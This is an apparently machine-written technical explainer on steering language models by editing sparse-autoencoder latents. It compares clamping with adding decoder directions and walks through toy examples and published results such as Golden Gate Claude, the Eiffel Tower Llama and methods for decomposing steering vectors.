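Rescaling cannot switch on an inactive latent. Yet when Ronge and colleagues steered with a latent for regret and sadness at a coefficient of 10, the model continued "Summer is the time of the year where I" in a sorrowful tone. Either the latent was already slightly active on those words, or the software added a fixed amount instead of rescaling and the paper's description is imprecise. Papers use "clamping" for different operations, so it is worth checking each paper's formula before comparing steering strengths.

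Researchers set a latent to zero mainly to find out what it contributes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "Sacramento" than with "Albany". They then set each active latent to zero at one token position at a time and measured again. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a latent's value was a poor guide to its effect.

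### Multiples of the maximum

A latent's raw value means little unless it is compared with that latent's usual range. In one autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest value seen for an Eiffel Tower latent was 4.77. *Easily evaluate SAE steered models with EleutherAI* reports that a latent for dogs reached 125.39 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Clamping both latents to 10 would set the Eiffel Tower latent to about twice its highest observed value and the dog latent to less than a tenth of its highest.

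Templeton and colleagues state the strength of an edit as a multiple of the highest value the latent reached on the autoencoder's training data. They found that interesting effects usually need a value outside the observed range. They suspect this is because related latents tend to be active together in ordinary text, whereas the edit raises only one of them. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever.

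### Naming latents

After training, latents are numbered but not labeled. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse and steer latents, has 131,072 of them for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers give a language model texts on which a latent is highly active, and it writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, they have a language model use it to predict the latent's values on other texts, then compute the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label "Eiffel Tower" on Neuronpedia based on the texts that activated the latent most strongly.

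A latent's strongest activations can make it look more specific than it is. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. The strongest were essentially all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's activations are irrelevant to the bridge, so its name gives "a false sense of security".

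Labels can also be wrong about strong activations. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labelled "references to coffee" that was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they turned it down, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on photographic exposure. In both cases, editing the latent affected the meaning that the label had missed, so steering can help test a label.

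A label also describes the texts that activate a latent, and may not describe what the latent does to the output. In Jedryszek and Crook's standard autoencoder, the correlation between a label's score and success at steering was only 0.06.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the language model's descriptions with tags that people had already written. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if that share passed a threshold. A latent matches a tag best when it picks out most of the posts with that tag and few others. A latent for sport in general would pick out the baseball posts but also many others, and one for a single team would miss most of the baseball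 posts. They kept the 50 best matches, after removing rare tags and latents with little effect on the output.

### Finding one latent among millions

Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept has to search for a latent. The simplest way is to give the model a phrase about the concept and see which latents are most active. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues' top five were:

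- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five are reasonable responses to the phrase, but they would presumably steer the model differently. On other prompts, the most active latents may concern only grammar or punctuation. Templeton and colleagues got better results by looking for latents that were active on every prompt in a set about the concept and inactive on contrasting prompts. People choose examples for DiffMean in a similar way, but here the examples select a ready-made direction. Templeton and colleagues also looked at latents with similar decoder directions, and sometimes ranked latents by their estimated effect on the output. The company Goodfire has automated the search with a tool that takes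 a requested behaviour, finds latents for it and sets their values.

An autoencoder may have no latent for the concept someone wants to edit. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list them all. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working latents. Common concepts can instead be split across several latents. The smallest autoencoder had one latent for San Francisco, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

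### Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge

Sparse autoencoders had worked on small models in 2023, but it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported results on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

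The Golden Gate Bridge latent, one of the 34 million, was active on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, although the prompt had nothing to do with bridges.

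Other latents had less obvious effects. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on other programming errors, such as dividing by zero. Setting this latent to three times its maximum activation made Claude invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times the maximum made Claude respond to code containing the bug with the output the code would have produced without the bug. When the input ended with one more prompt symbol, Claude rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

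Another latent was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers clamped it to five times its maximum activation while Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. This edit changed how Claude understood the code, not just which topic it brought up, so it is better evidence than the bridge edit that a latent can take part in the model's reasoning.

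Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with steering vectors in seven cases where the latent had worked. They built each vector as a difference in means, using the few examples that had been enough to find the latent, and tuned its strength by hand. In two cases the vector steered about as well as the latent. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent gave useful results. The setup favoured the latents, because it included only concepts on which a latent had worked and because vectors built from so few examples are noisy. Templeton and colleagues wrote that steering vectors might do as well or better with more data.

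Two days after the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to an edited model for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes some of the model's answers. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The demo made editing latents famous, but neither the demo nor the paper measured how often the edit worked or how much it harmed the answers.

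### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) set out to repeat the demo with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and to measure the results. Public autoencoders covered seven of the model's 32 layers, and Louapre chose layer 15, near the middle. Only one latent in that layer, the one with a maximum of 4.77, was clearly about the Eiffel Tower.

Setting the strength was difficult because the same value affected different prompts differently. When Louapre added 8 times the latent's decoder direction and asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure. At a strength of 11, it produced repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

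To find a compromise, Louapre tried strengths from 0 to 14 on 50 prompts. A language model, GPT-OSS, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. Louapre combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. An ordinary average would have favoured the unedited model, which follows instructions fluently and never mentions the tower.

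Below a strength of 5, the edit had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the tower appeared more often, but fluency and instruction following fell sharply. Above 10, the tower no longer appeared, and the output contained strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, though the curve was noisy.

Louapre then tested this setting on 400 other prompts and compared it with the unedited model, which was given a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every answer. The edited model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, while the prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency. The combined scores were 0.44 for the edit and 1.67 for the prompt. If every edited answer had received the average marks, the combined score would have been about 1.0, so many of the edited answers must have failed completely on at least one measure.

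The best strength was 1.8 times the latent's maximum, far below the five to ten times common in the Claude experiments. Louapre found that strengths above 20, or about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish, and could not explain the difference. It may come partly from measuring strength in multiples of a latent's maximum. Activations at layer 15 of Llama have a length of roughly 15. Louapre's best edit added a vector a little over half that long, while ten times the latent's maximum would add one about three times as long as the activation. If the bridge latent's maximum was small compared with Claude's activations, ten times that maximum could have been a much gentler edit. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to check this.

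When Louapre clamped the latent to 8.5 instead of adding the decoder direction, the model mentioned the tower more often and the other scores did not get worse. One possible reason is that adding goes too far once the model has started writing about the tower. The latent may then be near 4.77, so adding 8.5 raises it to about 13, while clamping holds it at 8.5. Louapre also suggests that clamping might overcome other latents that suppress mentions of the tower. This explanation is less plausible if the encoder's values are never negative, because clamping to 8.5 then never pushes harder than adding 8.5. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models, so the better choice may depend on the model or the concept.

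Louapre reduced the repetition by making token sampling less random and penalising tokens that had already appeared, which also improved fluency and instruction following. These settings would probably help with many edits that make a model repeat itself, so we can learn little about latents in particular from the improvement.

Louapre's last attempt used more latents. A search across the seven layers found 19 that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, and Louapre kept eight from the middle layers. Trying every combination of strengths would have taken too long, so an optimisation program picked each new combination based on earlier results. Editing all eight latents was only marginally better than editing one. The latents may have been duplicates of each other, or the scores may have been too noisy for the program to find the best combination.

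## When the two edits are the same

Editing a latent takes six steps and a second network, while steering takes one addition. But most of the six steps cancel out.

With f_j(h) for the value of latent j and d_j for its decoder direction, the decoder returns

ĥ = b_dec + f₁(h)·d₁ + f₂(h)·d₂ + …

Clamping latent j to c changes one term in this sum, so the decoder's output moves by (c − f_j(h))·d_j. The edit then adds back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ:

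h' = ĥ + (c − f_j(h))·d_j + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − f_j(h))·d_j

This leaves a steering edit with vector d_j and strength equal to the chosen value minus the value the encoder computed.

The derivation assumes only that the decoder is a weighted sum of fixed directions. It holds for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders, however badly the autoencoder reconstructs h. A poor autoencoder may have useless directions, but the rest of its reconstruction never reaches the later layers.

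### Two latents, two tokens

The earlier example had directions for "cat", d₁ = (1, 0), and "happy", d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Without the "dog" latent and the offsets of 0.25, the encoder for an activation (x₁, x₂) is

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75·x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(1.25·x₂)

For (3, 1), this gives f = (2.25, 1.25). The decoder returns 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1), so the reconstruction error here is zero. Clamping "cat" to 5 gives (5.75, 1), the same result as adding 2.75·d₁ to (3, 1).

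For (1, 2), x₁ − 0.75·x₂ is −0.5, so ReLU sets "cat" to zero. The same clamp now adds 5·d₁ and gives (6, 2). Adding 2.75·d₁ again would give (3.75, 2). Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that depends on the token.

On most tokens, a given latent is zero, so clamping it to c is exactly the same as adding c·d_j. In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, fewer than 300 of about 12 million working latents were active per token, so an average latent was active on fewer than one token in 39,000. The two edits differ only where the latent is already active, for example once Louapre's model has started writing about the Eiffel Tower.

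Clamping a latent differs less from adding a fixed amount when the clamp value is large. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575. If a latent is already at 20, clamping it to 575 adds 555, which is almost the same as adding 575.

Clamping a latent to a small value can push different tokens in opposite directions. Clamping "cat" to 2 lowers it at (3, 1), giving (2.75, 1), and raises it at (1, 2), giving (3, 2). The token that had less of "cat" ends up with the larger first entry. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition to avoid these sign flips, because they would make it hard to tell whether a latent has a consistent effect.

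Researchers sometimes want an edit that lowers a latent on some tokens and raises it on others. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) includes an edit called mean-ablation, which clamps a latent to its average value on a task. For these two tokens, the average of "cat" is 1.125, so the edit lowers "cat" by 1.125 on the first token and raises it by the same amount on the second. This removes the variation in "cat" without changing the average activation.

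Clamping a latent to 5 also doesn't guarantee that the encoder would compute 5 for the edited activation. For (6, 2), it computes 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The clamp added 5 because the latent was at 0, but the encoder's sum was −0.5 before the edit.

### Adding to a latent

If the operator adds a constant s to the latent instead of clamping it, the new value is f_j(h) + s. The encoder's value then cancels as well:

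h' = h + s·d_j

This is ordinary steering with d_j, and it needs no encoder. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, derived it to save computation. They wanted to generate texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as how insulting they are, so that social scientists could measure the effect on readers. The full procedure runs the encoder once and the decoder twice for every edit. Their program instead adds the decoder direction, scaled in proportion to the activation's length.

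In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B plays a council member replying to a resident who wants to ban leaf blowers. Without an edit, the model agrees with the resident. When the program adds the direction of an "insults" latent at 0.2 times the activation's length, the model politely objects. At 0.5 times, it tells the resident that "your advocacy remains irrelevant". The autoencoder supplied the direction but did not run while the model was writing.

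Many papers start from the short form. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a paper on sycophancy, describes the encoder and decoder and then steers with h + α·d_j. Wu and colleagues also used plain addition for the latents in AxBench.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses decoder directions as steering vectors to keep reconstruction error out of the edited activation. Adding the error back would have done the same, but a direction used on its own can be added at any layer, and the researchers tried several. A clamp is harder to move to another layer because the encoder was trained on the activations of one layer.

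The equivalence can fail if the edit takes a latent outside its normal range. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoders never produce negative values. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and someone subtracts 3 from the "cat" latent, which takes it from 2.25 to −0.75. If the program keeps the negative value, the edit gives (0, 1), the same as subtracting 3·d₁. A program that resets negative values to zero would instead subtract only 2.25·d₁ and give (0.75, 1).

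### Several latents at once

Changing several latents adds a weighted sum of their decoder directions:

h' = h + s₁·d₁ + s₂·d₂ + …

If the amounts are constant, the sum is one fixed vector. Adding 2 to "cat" and 1 to "happy" produces the same activation as steering with (2.6, 0.8). Converting an existing steering vector into a list of latents is harder.

*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) builds a vector like this to make a model answer in a particular language. The method encodes matching sentences in the target language and a reference language, then averages each latent over each set. It selects latents based on the contrast between the two averages, gives more weight to those with a larger contrast, and sets all other latents to zero. It then decodes the result into a steering vector. This is close to a difference in means, except that the method takes the difference between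 average latent values and discards most latents before returning to activation space.

A steering vector built by decoding a single list includes the decoder's bias, b_dec, unless the operator subtracts it. In the usual edit, b_dec cancels because it is part of both ĥ and the edited reconstruction.

Clamping several latents is different, because each has its own strength at each token. Suppose we clamp "cat" to 5 and "happy" to 2. At (3, 1) the edit adds 2.75·d₁ + 0.75·d₂ = (3.2, 0.6). At (1, 2) it adds 5·d₁ − 0.5·d₂ = (4.7, −0.4). These vectors point in different directions, so no single steering vector could produce both, even if its strength varied by token.

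### Zeroing a latent and ablating its direction

Setting a latent to zero is clamping with c = 0, so the edit subtracts f_j(h)·d_j. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) implements the edit as this subtraction, without running the decoder. The edit closely resembles directional ablation, which subtracts (h·d_j)·d_j when d_j has length one. Directional ablation sets the amount to remove by the dot product h·d_j instead of the latent's activation f_j(h).

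At (3, 1), zeroing the "cat" latent subtracts 2.25 from the first entry and gives (0.75, 1). Directional ablation subtracts 3 and gives (0, 1). The extra 0.75 comes from "happy", which points partly along the "cat" direction and contributes 1.25 × 0.6 to the first entry. At (1, 2), the "cat" latent is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing, but ablation still sets the first entry to zero and gives (0, 2).

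| Edit | Strength along d₁ | (3, 1) becomes | (1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2.75·d₁ | 2.75 | (5.75, 1) | (3.75, 2) |
| Clamp "cat" to 5 | 5 − f₁ | (5.75, 1) | (6, 2) |
| Clamp "cat" to 5 only if it is active | 5 − f₁, or 0 if f₁ = 0 | (5.75, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Set "cat" to zero | −f₁ | (0.75, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Ablate d₁ | −h·d₁ | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Which removal is more complete depends on how later layers read the concept. A layer that takes the dot product with (1, −0.75), as the encoder does, gets 0 after zeroing the latent, at (0.75, 1), and −0.75 after ablation, at (0, 1). For that layer, zeroing removes "cat" exactly and ablation removes too much. A layer that takes the dot product with (1, 0) gets 0.75 after zeroing and 0 after ablation, so zeroing leaves some of "cat" behind. Ablation ensures that nothing remains along a direction, but it also removes whatever other concepts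 contributed there.

Ablation can use an autoencoder's directions too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B that point in opposite directions. If the researchers raised one latent while the other was active, the two would partly cancel, so they first ablate everything in the space the two directions span. They then add the latent they want, at twice the value it had reached earlier in the text.

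### Dropping the reconstruction error

All of this assumes that the edit adds the reconstruction error back. Without that step,

h' = h + (c − f_j(h))·d_j − (h − ĥ)

and the edit also subtracts the error. At (1, 2) the latents are (0, 2.5), which decode to (1.5, 2). The activation has moved by 0.5 before anyone edits anything, and clamping "cat" to 5 gives (6.5, 2) instead of (6, 2). At (3, 1) the error is zero and dropping it does no harm. The extra change therefore varies from token to token, and the operator has no control over it.

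In a real model, the autoencoder's reconstruction error can be as large as the edit. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, the error contained up to 35% of the variance, so its typical length could be up to √0.35, or about 0.59, of an activation's typical distance from the average. Louapre's best Eiffel Tower edit moved an activation roughly as far, though the models differ and the measures are not quite the same.

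*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes clamping a latent and passing the decoder's output straight to the next part of the model. Arad and colleagues' formula does the same. One way to isolate the latent's effect in such experiments is to compare the edited model with one that encodes and decodes every activation but leaves the latents unchanged. Feldman and colleagues instead keep the reconstruction error in their formula to preserve the original model's performance.

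### What still differs

The clearest difference is where the direction comes from. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used the formula h' = h + α·v for both methods, with v either a difference in mean activations or the decoder direction of a sparse-autoencoder latent. The means were taken over prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Xie then steered Gemma 2 9B on prompts without the instruction and measured how often it followed the instruction anyway. Steering with the difference in means produced JSON 97.56% of the time. Steering with each of three latents whose labels mentioned JSON produced it 43.9%, 25.61% and 0% of the time.

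For writing in lowercase, the gap was much smaller. The difference in means succeeded 95.56% of the time, and two latents succeeded 91.11% and 92.22% of the time, although neither latent's label was obviously related to lowercase. All of these results came from single runs on small sets of prompts. Xie also used very different strengths for the two methods, 2 for the difference in means and 200 for the latents, probably because a difference in means is as long as a real change in activations, while decoder directions usually have length one.

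The two methods also differ in what sets the strength, though either can use almost any rule. On maths problems, steering with a latent at constant strength made Xie's models repeat words ("Since Since Since"), so Xie started with a strength of 400 or 600 and let it decay to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. The same schedule would work with any vector.

Clamping doesn't require an autoencoder either. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) analyses it as an alternative to addition for trained steering vectors. For a vector v of length one, a natural version is

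h' = h + (c − h·v)·v

and setting c to zero turns it into directional ablation. With v = d₁ and c = 5, the activation (3, 1) becomes (5, 1), whereas clamping the latent gave (5.75, 1). Here the autoencoder contributes a separate way of measuring the concept. Its encoder discounts the part of the first entry that belongs to "happy", and a dot product with v does not.

The encoder can also limit the edit to places where a latent is active. To make a model unable to use dangerous knowledge, Farrell and colleagues (2024) clamped a chosen latent to a negative value whenever it was above zero. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, developed the method further on Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that were often active on text related to bioweapons and rarely on harmless biology, and clamped five of them to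 −300 wherever they were active.

With a clamp that large, the latent's exact value hardly matters. Clamping changes a latent at 1 by −301 and a latent at 20 by −320. In effect, clamping each latent adds a nearly fixed steering vector at certain tokens. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on harmless subjects fell only from 57.1% to 55.2%.

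The latent that triggers the edit doesn't have to be the one that changes. In another version, Khoriaty and colleagues clamped a different latent, labelled as refusal, to −500 whenever any of ten bioweapons latents rose above 0.05. Accuracy fell to 27.2% on the hazardous questions and 53.5% on the harmless ones. A negative value should push the model away from refusing, so the edit may have worked by disrupting the model on those tokens rather than by making it decline to answer. A linear probe could trigger the edit just as well, and the edit could be adding a difference-in-means vector.

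## Describing a steering vector with autoencoder latents

Any list of latent values decodes to a steering vector. People would also like to go the other way, because whoever builds a vector knows which examples went into it but not everything it carries. The "be concise" vector that Claude built for Hennara and colleagues, for example, also made the model skip its reasoning. If someone could write a vector as a short weighted sum of labelled decoder directions,

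v ≈ c₁·d₁ + c₂·d₂ + …

they could look for the unwanted parts and remove them before steering.

### Feeding the vector to the encoder

An encoder already turns activations into lists of latents, so the obvious method is to give it v. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that this gives misleading lists, for two reasons. They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, by contrastive activation addition on 340 pairs of prompts. It came from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, where steering worked best, and they encoded it with an autoencoder from Gemma Scope. They also encoded a vector of zeros, which carries no concept at all. These were the most active latents:

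| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latent 4888: 95.04 | Latent 4888: 89.06 |
| 2 | Latent 15603: 36.34 | Latent 15603: 35.94 |
| 3 | Latent 12695: 22.64 | Latent 7589: 19.80 |
| 4 | Latent 7589: 18.89 | Latent 15471: 11.84 |
| 5 | Latent 2350: 11.35 | Latent 2350: 10.74 |

Four of the vector's top five latents are also in the zero vector's top five, with almost the same values. Those values can only come from the encoder's bias, b_enc. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that latent 4888 was the main component of corrigibility.

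On ordinary text, the encoder's bias cancels a default component that activations have regardless of the text. Suppose this component contributes −8 to some latent and the bias adds 8. A text with a little of the concept then gives −8 + 1 + 8 = 1, as it should. But a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the default component has already been subtracted out. If the vector contributes the same 1, the encoder still adds 8 and returns 9, while a zero vector would give 8.

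Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so the bias has a larger relative effect. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Tripling it in this example gives 3 + 8 = 11, but the −8 is still missing.

The other problem is that an encoder never returns negative values. The toy DiffMean vector from earlier, (2, −1), equals 2.75 times the "cat" direction minus 1.25 times the "happy" direction, because the texts with the concept had more "cat" and less "happy" than the texts without it. An encoder without offsets returns 2.75 for "cat" and zero for "happy", which decodes to (2.75, 0) and omits the decrease in "happy".

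This matters a lot for the corrigibility vector, because 51.2% of the latents that were active on either set of prompts were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The vector should therefore contain negative amounts of those latents.

The encoder can also represent a negative amount of one latent as a positive amount of another. In the toy autoencoder, "dog" has the direction (−1, 0), the opposite of "cat". A vector that removes two lengths of "cat" is (−2, 0), which the encoder represents as two lengths of "dog". Mayne and colleagues found a real case with latents 14004 and 3517, whose directions have a cosine of −0.82. Latent 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, while 3517 was rarely active on either set of prompts. For the steering vector, however, the encoder gave zero for 14004 and a positive value for 3517. Subtracting the direction of 14004 moves an activation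 roughly the same way as adding the direction of 3517, but only the subtraction matches what was in the prompts.

### Choosing latents without the encoder

The decoder directions may still be good even if the encoder is the wrong tool for choosing among them. In a companion note to Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Lewis Smith discarded the encoder and chose the latents with gradient pursuit. This algorithm starts with an empty list and adds the latent whose direction best matches the vector. It then adjusts the amounts of all the latents chosen so far and repeats the process on the part of the vector that remains unexplained, until the list has the desired length.

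For (2, −1), the algorithm first picks "cat" with an amount of 2, which leaves (0, −1). If amounts can't be negative, it stops there, because no direction in the toy autoencoder points that way. The result, (2, 0), is closer to the vector than the encoder's (2.75, 0), but it still leaves out "happy".

If amounts can be negative, the algorithm also selects "happy" and finds the exact answer, 2.75 of "cat" and −1.25 of "happy". But −2.75 of "dog" would fit just as well as 2.75 of "cat", and we can't choose between them from the vector alone. Gradient pursuit therefore fixes the problem with the bias but leaves the signs ambiguous.

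Smith found that gradient pursuit preserved the model's predictions on ordinary activations better than the encoder did with the same number of latents. Gradient pursuit did very poorly when random directions replaced the decoder's, so the learned directions matter. The few latents Smith inspected by hand seemed about equally interpretable with either method. A more powerful search could still find combinations of latents that rebuild a vector well but that the model doesn't use.

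Another option is to train a new autoencoder on the steering vectors themselves, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does. The decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions with non-negative coefficients. Because the training data are differences, the autoencoder can learn a separate direction for "less happy" if many vectors need one. However, the new latents have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

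### Subtracting after encoding

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding each example first and then subtracting the encodings. This way, the encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative amounts.

On the four toy texts, the average "cat" value is 2.25 with the concept and 0.125 without it. For "happy", the averages are 1.25 and 2.5. The differences are 2.125 and −1.25, so both signs are right, but they decode to (1.375, −1) instead of (2, −1). The first coordinate is 0.625 too low because the autoencoder reconstructs the text at (1, 3) as (2.25, 3). Since this method encodes two sets of examples, reconstruction error in either set can affect the result.

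Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind had already tried something similar on GPT-2 XL, using two of Turner and colleagues' steering vectors. They judged each edit by how often the output contained words from a list and by how much the edit raised the model's loss on ordinary text.

The wedding vector was the difference between the model's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Its latents represented many things besides weddings, including plurals, words ending in "-ly", and the spaces that padded the prompts to equal length. Steering with only the interpretable latents from the first prompt worked much worse than steering with the original vector. Encoding both prompts and subtracting all of the second prompt's latents from the first's worked better, but was still notably worse than the original vector at medium strengths.

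Some of the missing effect came from the prompt that Conmy and Nanda subtracted. They started with the latents most active on the first prompt, and the vector improved drastically when they also included the top three or five that were active only on the second. They didn't know why these latents mattered so much, but the result fits Mayne and colleagues' later finding that about half of the relevant latents have negative amounts.

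The autoencoder was more useful for cleaning up the vector than for rebuilding it. When Conmy and Nanda removed the two directions for padding spaces from the original vector, it steered better for the same damage to the model, and the stray double spaces disappeared from the output. This edit depends on only two decoder directions being right, and it keeps the parts of the vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

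For anger, they skipped the decomposition and used only the decoder direction of the most active latent on the word "Anger". This worked better than the full difference between "Anger" and "Calm". That latent accounted for only 16% of the total latent activity on the token.

### Filtering out small differences

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, automate this kind of cleaning. They encode all the examples, keep the k latents whose averages differ most between the two sets, and set the rest to zero. They then decode, add the reconstruction error back, and use the filtered activations to compute a difference in means or train a linear probe.

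Because they add the error back, the filter only subtracts the latents it drops. For a difference in means, the new vector is

v' = v − Σ Δᵢ·dᵢ

where the sum runs over the dropped latents and Δᵢ is the difference between latent i's two averages. The dropped latents are the ones with the smallest differences, so each changes the vector only a little. The filter would probably keep something like the padding spaces, which differed a lot between the two wedding prompts.

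Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts for each. They defined success as the increase in the share of answers that showed the behaviour. With the best k for each behaviour, filtering improved the success of the difference-in-means vector on five of the six, including sycophancy, where it rose from 16% to 26%.

But choosing the best of four settings for each behaviour makes a method look better than it is, especially when each prompt counts for two percentage points. With the same k for every behaviour, the difference in means averages 19.7% without the filter and between 19.0% and 23.3% with it. For linear probes, the average falls from 17.3% to between 12.3% and 16.3%. So filtering may help a difference in means slightly, and it seems to hurt probes.

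### Steering by measured effects

While the methods above describe what a vector contains, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use latents to describe how a vector changes the model's output. They generate many short texts with and without the steering vector, run each text back through the model, and encode the activations with the autoencoder. They then measure the vector's effect on each latent by subtracting its average value on the unsteered texts from its average value on the steered texts.

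A latent's effects can differ from its label. One latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years, which tend to come next in such dates. Another latent is active on "say", and steering with it raises the activation of a latent for "hello".

To find a vector with a wanted effect, Chalnev and colleagues first measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, all decoder directions from a larger autoencoder. They set the strength of each so that it raised the model's loss by the same amount. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects y of any vector x:

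y = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, is the direction that raises latent j fastest according to the formula. The bias b is the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every vector. The steering vector for latent j is

s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

scaled to length one. The first term pushes towards the chosen latent, and the second pushes against the side effects that steering tends to have in general. The formula doesn't hold every other latent fixed, so the vector can still raise latents that are closely related to the target.

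Chalnev and colleagues called this SAE-targeted steering and tested it on nine topics. The model continued the words "I think", and GPT-4o mini rated the text for the topic and for coherence. The scores below are the product of the two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1, at the best strength for each method:

| Topic | Difference in means | Decoder direction | SAE-targeted steering |
|---|---|---|---|
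| London | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Wedding | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average of all nine | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The targeted vectors performed clearly better on seven of the nine topics, and results were broadly similar on the larger Gemma 2 9B. At very high strengths, the London vector produced only texts about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The method needs tens of thousands of measurements for each model, and it can steer only towards concepts that have a latent. The tests covered 32-token continuations by models with no chat training, so they don't show how well the method would work in a conversation.

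### Language vectors built from latents

Language control is a convenient test for vectors built from latents, because a program can check which language a model used. Most methods compare texts in several languages, and many need matching translations. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses only text in the target language and strings of random tokens. It keeps the latents that are active on every sentence, then discards those that are also active on the random strings. This removes almost all the latents, because they respond to things like punctuation and whitespace, and usually leaves fewer than five for each language.

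The steering vector is the sum of these latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's average value. Steering with just the strongest latent worked nearly as well. Skipping the random-token filter made the model about 18 times less likely to answer in the right language.

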